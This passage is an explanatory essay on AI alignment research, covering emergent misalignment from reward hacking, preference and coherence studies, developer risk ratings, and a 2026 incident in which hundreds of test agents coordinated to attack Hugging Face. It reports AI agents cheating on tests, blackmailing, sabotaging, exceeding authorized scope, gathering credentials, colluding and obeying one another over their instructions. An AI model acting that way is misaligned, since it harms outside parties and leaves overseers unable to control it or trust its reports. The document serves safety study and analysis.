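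Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. The researchers then put the models in several invented situations, including one where a model could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, but not in models that never learned to cheat. Giving models permission to cheat kept misalignment close to the level of those that never cheated. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models they tested.

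These results make bad goals seem easier to create by accident. Nobody had to reward the models for sabotaging safety research or harming a colleague. A developer who left a loophole in a programming exercise could get a model that was worse in many ways, although checking the model for broad changes might reveal the problem.

### Remedies that hide the problem

A model can pass such checks and still be misaligned in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary, helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like computer code, the rate was 22 percent, and for GPT-4.1, a related model, it was 31 percent.

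In another experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were for fish, and each of those contained a poisonous ingredient. After this training, GPT-4o gave normal answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 9 percent of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Later training on good examples didn't fully solve this. After GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code, the researchers trained them on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests, but prompts that resembled code still brought out the bad behavior. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In some tests, a sentence worded like the original permission triggered misalignment even when it meant the opposite. Using examples that the model itself had written, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate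 it. Both changes bring the experiment closer to how companies train their models.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a fairly simple explanation for these patterns, based on how close each question is to the training examples in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. In all twelve settings tested, closer questions were more likely to get bad answers after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the effect varies across questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict where it would appear.

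This might let developers predict where damage will appear instead of testing everything, but they would need to know which training examples were bad. A superintelligence with a real chance to take control would also be in a situation unlike any in its training, and it isn't obvious which training examples that situation would most resemble.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view under questioning and in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the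 other models.

So a model can state a belief consistently and still respond to later training as if it believed something else. This makes it less reliable to check a model's values by asking about them and seeing whether the answers stay consistent.

### Good training can spread too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested the opposite of emergent misalignment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and willingness to accept correction. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations. Thirty of those improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

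They also restricted the added conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14 to 40 percent. A more general measure of alignment rose only from 84 to 88 percent, which could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, the researchers trained models to give unsafe medical advice, and a model with the broader good training kept more of its good behavior than the comparison model.

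*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained only to be helpful. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of good examples also made the model safer in categories left out of the training data.

Anthropic's work on blackmail suggests that training examples are more effective when they include the reasons for good behavior as well as the behavior itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehavior on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and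 the model gave advice.

Training on the conversations gives better evidence of a change in the model's character, because they didn't closely resemble the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on examples that did, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Invented documents also helped here, though they failed in the reward-hacking experiment. Training one experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can give a model new associations but don't easily replace old ones, such as the link between cheating and being bad. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

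Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behavior comes from a single underlying character by checking whether OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, that did well on one alignment test also did well on others. The average correlation between tests was only about 0.1. One common factor explained 28 percent of the differences between scores, compared with the 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. The models do seem to have a general tendency to behave well, but it is so weak that a model's honesty about medicine, for example, reveals little about how it will respond to an attempt to correct it. Willingness to accept correction remained a relative weakness of recent models, though people would need it most if the other training failed.

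### From the test to a superintelligence

An experiment can show that a behavior is possible and identify some of its causes, but it can't easily show how common the behavior will be in use. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted those situations to particular models, so Gemini's interference in 19 of 20 runs doesn't mean it would interfere with 95 percent of real projects.

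Tests that find no bad behavior are also limited evidence of safety. Suppose a model does something terrible in one run out of 1,000. A test of 20 runs would miss this 98 percent of the time (0.999²⁰), and a test of 1,000 runs would still miss it 37 percent of the time. A million uses would produce about 1,000 cases. More test runs would help only if the test situation resembled real use.

Repeating these tests wouldn't reveal what a much stronger system wants. A model that succeeded at blackmail in them would only have stayed in operation a little longer, so a system indifferent to human survival might not have tried it if it was waiting for better odds. The most direct test of Thorstad's question would give a system a real chance to cause a catastrophe by avoiding shutdown, and nobody could run that test safely.

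## How goals and errors change as models grow

Nobody can safely test a superintelligence, so some researchers give the same questions to models of different sizes and see whether a tendency grows or shrinks as the models become more capable. A steady trend would give some idea of what to expect from a superintelligence, as long as the measured tendency still matters at that level.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models become more consistent as they grow. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger models have more consistent preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that on hard tasks, larger models may fail in less consistent ways. Which kind of consistency grows matters because a system needs fairly settled goals before it makes sense to ask whether it is benevolent or indifferent.

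### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the *Hot Mess* paper, questioned the usual fear that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue the wrong goal very consistently. His "hot mess" theory is that more intelligent systems tend to behave less consistently. He observed that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they often undermine themselves and change their objectives.

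To test this, Hägele and colleagues usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the separate answers differ from that average. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias. If it picks the right option on some attempts and various wrong ones on others, much of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

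error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The researchers add up the variance over all the questions and divide it by the total error. The result is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent tendency.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the software repairs, they recorded which of the program's tests each attempt passed.

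In every setting, models' errors were less consistent on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same task. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual were much less consistent than shorter ones, though they succeeded about equally often.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence could be due to the questions. A short, plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to almost any. There is also reason to doubt that length itself is the cause, because error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget.

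Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors on both the easy and the hardest general-knowledge questions. Their errors were more consistent on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones they tended to be less consistent, because variance fell more slowly than bias. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argues that the paper emphasizes its results selectively. He says that larger models were as consistent as smaller ones, or more so, in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied under the post that two of the three settings in which they studied intelligence show a clear increase in incoherence.

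One of those settings is a survey in which separate groups of people ranked the intelligence and the coherence of AI models, animals, famous people and organizations. The people ranking coherence gave lower ranks to the entities that the other group considered more intelligent. These rankings reflect people's impressions and are weak evidence about danger, since a large company may seem less coherent than a thermostat but can accomplish far more.

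The other is an artificial task in which the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers take this to suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it steadily. RobertM objects that the smaller models were bad at the task, not pursuing a wrong objective, and that the measure counts their lack of ability as bias.

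### What this implies about wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down.

This invented example shows what we can and can't learn from a rise in error-incoherence. The first row gives a small model's errors, and the other rows give two ways the model might change as it grows.

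| Invented model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Large model, improved | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Large model, not improved | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 50% |

Consistent error has fallen by four fifths in the improved model, as the researchers' conclusion would lead us to hope, but is unchanged in the model that hasn't improved. Error-incoherence is 50 percent in both, so a rise from 25 to 50 percent doesn't by itself show that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal has become less likely. The real models were more like the improved one, because their errors fell as they grew.

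But even the fall in bias may have little to do with goals. On a science test, bias is mostly ignorance, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.06 would show that the model had learned some science, not that it had become less likely to have goals people don't share.

Hägele and colleagues recognize a related limit. They divide bias into the model's failure to do what its training rewarded and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people intended. They think this gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate when developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose that 0.05 of the improved model's 0.06 came from a badly chosen reward. Further progress might remove every other error, leaving a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, with a total error of 0.05 and an error-incoherence of zero.

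Error-incoherence can also rise just because a behavior becomes rare. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, when it should never do it. With squared error, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), so the total error is p and error-incoherence is 1 − p. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment in 19 of 20 runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 overrode its team in 2 of 20, which gives 90 percent. A model that tried to seize power in one run out of a thousand would score 99.9 percent, even if it planned carefully each time and always had the same aim.

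RobertM makes a similar point with a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is inconsistent, and he asks whether that should reassure anyone. The author who replied to him thinks it should, because any wrong goal the model pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time. That would make it harder for many copies to cooperate on a long plan, but the author is assuming that wrong goals vary in the same way as wrong answers on a test.

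A deceptive system would be a more serious problem for the measure. If it behaved well whenever people could check, its consistent goal would not appear as bias in the test results. The paper's author says that a deceptive schemer fits their framework because it would consistently achieve an outcome people don't want. That is true once the system acts on its goal, which might be after the point of no return.

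Another commenter gives a better argument for the paper's relevance. Many pessimists expect a powerful system's general ability to achieve things to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system should fail consistently, because it would be competently pursuing a different goal. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against this expectation. The same commenter thinks the paper should have presented its results as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

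The evidence is weaker still for a superintelligence that can check its own work. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, which reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. If the improved model in the table averaged six independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 50 to 14 percent. They note that a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. It could still compare many plans before acting, and its remaining errors would then be mostly consistent ones.

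Some of the paper's critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence". An author conceded that it had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team also revised the blog post, parts of which one of them called sloppy. He still defended the underlying approach, because trends measured in small systems have often held for much larger ones and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. This is a good reason to measure trends, but a trend in test errors would at best predict a superintelligence's test errors.

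### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences, which have no right answer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference between two outcomes may always pick the same letter.

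They used these choices to give each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for some randomness in the model's answers. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 percent of the time. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences fit together.

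Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, circular preferences like those in Omohundro's example of Memphis, New York and Chicago appeared in less than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The value that more capable models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

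This gives some support to Omohundro's claim that capable systems will come to act as if they maximized utility. However, the models had no way to rewrite themselves and gained nothing by being consistent. Larger models from different companies also had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlaps.

GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But larger models generally gave lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though some of the more capable models did not. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, with no clear trend by size.

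Mazeika and colleagues also measured how willing models were to have their values changed. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed, and checked whether the model disliked a reversal more when the original preference was stronger. This tendency was greater in larger models. It resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Part of the trend may arise because small models that answer almost at random have no strong preferences about anything, including changes to their values.

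### How much the wording matters

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording of the questions affected the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the labels and put long technical logs before them. The models' rankings hardly changed.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a more meaningful change by asking five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared the results with those from asking the question alone. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average, 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

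Some of the changes affected preferences that matter for correcting a system. When the context was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the context was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A developer who asked only the question without any context would have missed this.

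The models still preferred saving a life to receiving money, so the broad order of their preferences did not change. But these results undermine precise claims about how much a model values one thing compared with another. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the context changes what the model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects. Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if values became more fixed as models grew. But five models from four companies are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

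It is also unclear whether these preferences motivate the models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found coherent preferences in seven newer models and then tried to use them as rewards. They told a model that if its essay, translation or other writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges then compared writing done for a high-ranked outcome with writing done for a low-ranked one, without knowing which was which.

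| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome with low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit encouragement to do well with no such encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome with no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to, but offering them an outcome they preferred made almost no difference. In the last row, however, models did worse work when it would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, so the drop may reflect that training rather than the model's own ranking. A made-up sponsor may also be a poor test of what a model would do with a real opportunity.

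We may learn more about a model's goals by watching what it does when its choices have consequences than by asking it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

### Whether the two studies conflict

*The Hot Mess of AI* mostly measures how consistent a model's errors are, while *Utility Engineering* mostly measures how consistent its preferences are. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without contradiction and still give a different wrong answer each time it is asked the same hard physics question.

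The two studies' findings agree where their tasks are most alike. Choosing between "A" and "B" is easy for a model, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models become more consistent on easy tasks. But the studies' forecasts conflict. Mazeika and colleagues expect coherent values to guide what future systems do, while Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, complex tasks to follow no stable goal.

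To decide between these forecasts, researchers would need to track a model's preferences through long tasks. They could give many copies of a model real choices over several weeks of work and check whether the copies kept steering toward the same unrequested outcome. If each copy steered toward a different outcome, that would fit the hot mess theory. Neither study ran this test, so both sets of results are still compatible with a superintelligence that has stable goals.

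### Asking models whether they want to stay aligned

Models that want to be aligned might correct their own values as they become more capable, as Garriga-Alonso hopes. A LessWrong post from December 2025, *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, tested a version of this idea on 22 models from five companies. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move toward by itself. If alignment were an attractor, developers would only need to get a model close enough to it.

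The author asked each model to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much it would want to have more or less of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness, intelligence and obedience. The models usually answered each question five times. The author had scored each trait for how aligned it was, and calculated the correlation between those scores and the models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers followed the scores perfectly, and 0 would mean that there was no relationship.

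Aligned traits tend to have pleasant names, so a model might be choosing them only because the words are pleasant. The author therefore repeated the calculation after removing the effect of how pleasant people find each word.

| Model | Correlation with alignment scores | After removing the effect of pleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
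| GPT-5.1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.04 | −0.29 |

Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking, but preferences otherwise differed widely between companies' models. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek still favored aligned traits after the adjustment, while xAI's Grok models did not. The author concludes that alignment is something developers aim for and that models would not develop it by themselves.

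That conclusion is reasonable for the strongest version of the idea, in which any capable model would drift toward alignment however people trained it. It is less of a problem for Garriga-Alonso, who mainly claims that existing methods work when developers use them. The test also doesn't observe any model changing itself. To find out whether alignment is an attractor, researchers would have to push a model slightly away from alignment and see whether it moves back.

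The scores depend on a definition of alignment that counts "docile" and "submissive" as good traits and "autonomous" as a bad one. Most models favored being helpful and honest but were lukewarm about or opposed to being controllable or obedient. Someone hoping for a benevolent superintelligence might not mind this, but it is worrying for anyone who expects to correct a system's mistakes.

Self-reports are weak evidence because developers train models to give answers that people approve of. A system indifferent to human survival could get a perfect score if it could predict which answers people wanted. GPT-4o's answers were strongly against becoming more manipulative and somewhat against becoming more sycophantic, although users widely criticized it for flattering and manipulating them. Grok 4.1 rated the same trait 1 on some occasions and 5 on others.

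These results show no clear effect of size. GPT-5-Mini scored higher than both the smaller GPT-5-Nano and the larger GPT-5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than the larger Sonnet 4.5. Differences in training seem to matter more. They also complicate developers' comparisons of successive models, since a new model usually differs from the last in training as well as size. If a model's values depend mainly on how its developer trained it, extrapolating from past models won't reveal the values of a superintelligence trained by new methods.

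## The record of released models and the incidents of 2026

If training shapes a model's values more than size does, successive released models should show whether training is improving. Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on their pre-release tests. By most of the developers' own measures, newer models misbehave less often. But in 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from its models, and agents running on OpenAI's models attacked another company.

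### Rarer misbehavior, higher risk

In November 2025, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behavior. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. *Overview*, an online summary of its system card, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8 percent, from 25 percent two generations earlier. The success rate of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads, fell from about 20 percent to almost zero.

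Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But Anthropic noticed "some concerning hints" of evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's ratings of overall risk, however, rose. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk "very low but not negligible". In June 2026 the company rated the alignment risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the model's risk rating as very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", one step higher than "very low".

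Mythos Preview shows how behavior and risk can part ways. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". As *Section 4a* of the same online summary notes, the company also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Both can be true because risk depends on how much harm a model can do when it misbehaves, as well as on how often it misbehaves:

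expected harm = number of uses × chance of misbehavior per use × harm per case.

A fall from 25 percent to 0.8 percent makes misbehavior about 31 times rarer in tests, though the same may not be true in real use. Even if it were, expected harm would rise if each case did more than about 31 times as much damage. If people also gave the new model ten times as much work, expected harm would rise if each case did a little over three times as much damage.

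Anthropic gives reasons to expect both increases. Mythos Preview is much better at programming and cybersecurity, which helps it get around restrictions, and people let it work with less supervision than any earlier model. In one case, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation. The model took down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful.

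A superintelligence would be an extreme case of this problem. Each generation of models could fail less often than the last and still put people in more danger, because the harm from a single failure could grow faster than the failure rate fell.

The ratings also come from the company that sells the models. Anthropic chooses the tests, runs most of them and assigns the ratings. A company trying only to look good probably wouldn't have called its new model its riskiest, so the ratings deserve some trust, but outsiders can't easily check them.

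Better detection makes recorded rates of misbehavior even harder to compare across models. Anthropic says that its monitoring and alignment assessments have improved since Opus 4.6. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests, and the company goes from catching 20 percent of these cases to catching 60 percent. The recorded rate would triple, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, even though the model hadn't changed. The recorded rate could also fall if models became better at recognizing when they are being tested.

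### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's record is less steady. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz judged that model's alignment similar to its predecessors'. OpenAI claimed a large improvement for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and called it "our most aligned model". As evidence, the company cited a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what people have authorized. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0 percent.

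Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite trend. It reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software the target depends on. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off.

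Outside evaluators saw similar behavior before the release. In their simulations, Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked a human for permission and then continued without waiting for an answer. The security company Socket notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI described these findings in Astra's system card but left them out of the launch announcement.

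The two sets of results could differ because OpenAI's test was closer to Astra's training. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face attack, and by late August it was already training models to stop when a task is impossible and to stay within their permissions. It was building many of these advances into its next generation of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on blackmail had the same weakness, because that test was also close to the model's training.

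Astra is also a better hacker than Sol. Suppose both models attempted an unauthorized attack in 30 percent of runs. If Sol succeeded in 21 percent of its attempts and Astra in 97 percent, the rates of completed attacks would be about 6.3 and 29.1 percent. Skill could therefore explain almost all of the difference between the models, even if they were equally willing to break the rules. Counting failed attempts separately would help show whether it does. A more skillful model is still more dangerous to its targets, even if it is no more willing to attack.

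Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. An improvement in one model evidently does not guarantee the same improvement in the developer's next model, even a few weeks later. The decision also shows that tests can catch a problem before release, at least when the model doesn't hide it.

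### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a flag, a secret string that proves the attack worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without unrestricted internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

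Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI as outside researchers, examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate bad behavior.

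Most agents already had their answers, because within hours of setting up a message board they had worked out from public information how to calculate the flag for any task. They had no need to steal answers from Hugging Face's datasets, although that would be the obvious motive and Fortune (2026) described the agents in July as looking for answers there.

The agents didn't simply submit the flag they had calculated, because some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. An agent that had already seen its calculated flag called itself "poisoned", since the evidence was in its record. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held data from other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

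The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

Wijk and colleagues looked more closely at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Most had several motives.

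| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 percent of these agents was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30 percent it was to find solutions or other agents' records. These numbers are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, classified the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so the results may be too charitable.

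OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more than Wijk and colleagues do. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score and never aimed to harm Hugging Face. This behavior fits the definition of indifference better than that of hostility.

### Resource-seeking, zeal or bad instructions

Some of the agents' behavior looks like the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Two thirds of the agents in the table sought infrastructure or credentials with many possible uses. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for what they called the "collective". The first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers later coordinated others. It had only a vague idea of what it might find, but it had a large budget left and thought it could help other agents.

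The agents showed much less interest in their own survival, which they weighed against other aims and often gave up for very little. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, and one agreed after another agent asked whether it would accept "permadeath". Many volunteers believed they had little to lose because they thought they were poisoned. Another agent proposed a script that would spy on the scorer and report back after the agent's run had ended. It later deleted its copy of the script because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

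Overzealous pursuit of the task explains more of the agents' behavior. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they could reason at greater length.

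The most active organizer on the board also behaved as this explanation predicts. It hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs the agents had to attack. When the agents it had assigned found none, it seemed to lose interest. If it had valued control of computers for its own sake, it would have had a reason to continue.

An agent that is zealous about its task may also seek resources, though. Omohundro's chess robot gathers resources because it is devoted to chess. To find out whether an agent has come to value resources beyond its task, researchers would need to know what it does with them after the task is finished.

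Bad instructions explain the attack less well than they explain Gemini's behavior in the shutdown experiments. OpenAI had made it clear that agents should use only the intended flaw. Many agents recognized that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Yet more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account because it considered that social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

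The agents' behavior still depended heavily on their circumstances. OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks, and they rarely gave up. The company later found that the system prompt and software ChatGPT normally uses can reduce models' tendency to break into infrastructure on these tasks more than a hundredfold. Agents also treated messages from one another as instructions. One stopped because it thought it shouldn't do unauthorized harm, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

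Some of the zeal probably came from training. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that complex cheating became more common as training went on. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work together made them more likely to look for one another when they weren't supposed to.

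The best explanation seems to be that training made the agents too determined to get a good score, which led them to gather resources. Concern for people appeared in their reasoning but rarely changed what they did. An agent could notice that an attack was unethical and still continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A superintelligence that had some concern for people but gave it too little weight to protect them would be very dangerous.

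Researchers could test this explanation by telling agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted a good score would submit the flag and stop, while agents that wanted resources for other reasons would keep collecting them. Researchers could test the same thing by leaving useful credentials within reach after the task was over. They could also give agents credit for reporting that a task was impossible, or explicitly forbid attacks on outside systems. If either change stopped the attacks, that would suggest zeal or poor instructions had caused them.

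METR also wants investigators to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, The Decoder reports. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both from the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators also could not question the research model. OpenAI has since shut it down and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the model. This is a sensible precaution, but it keeps anyone outside the company from running the experiments that would best reveal these agents' goals.

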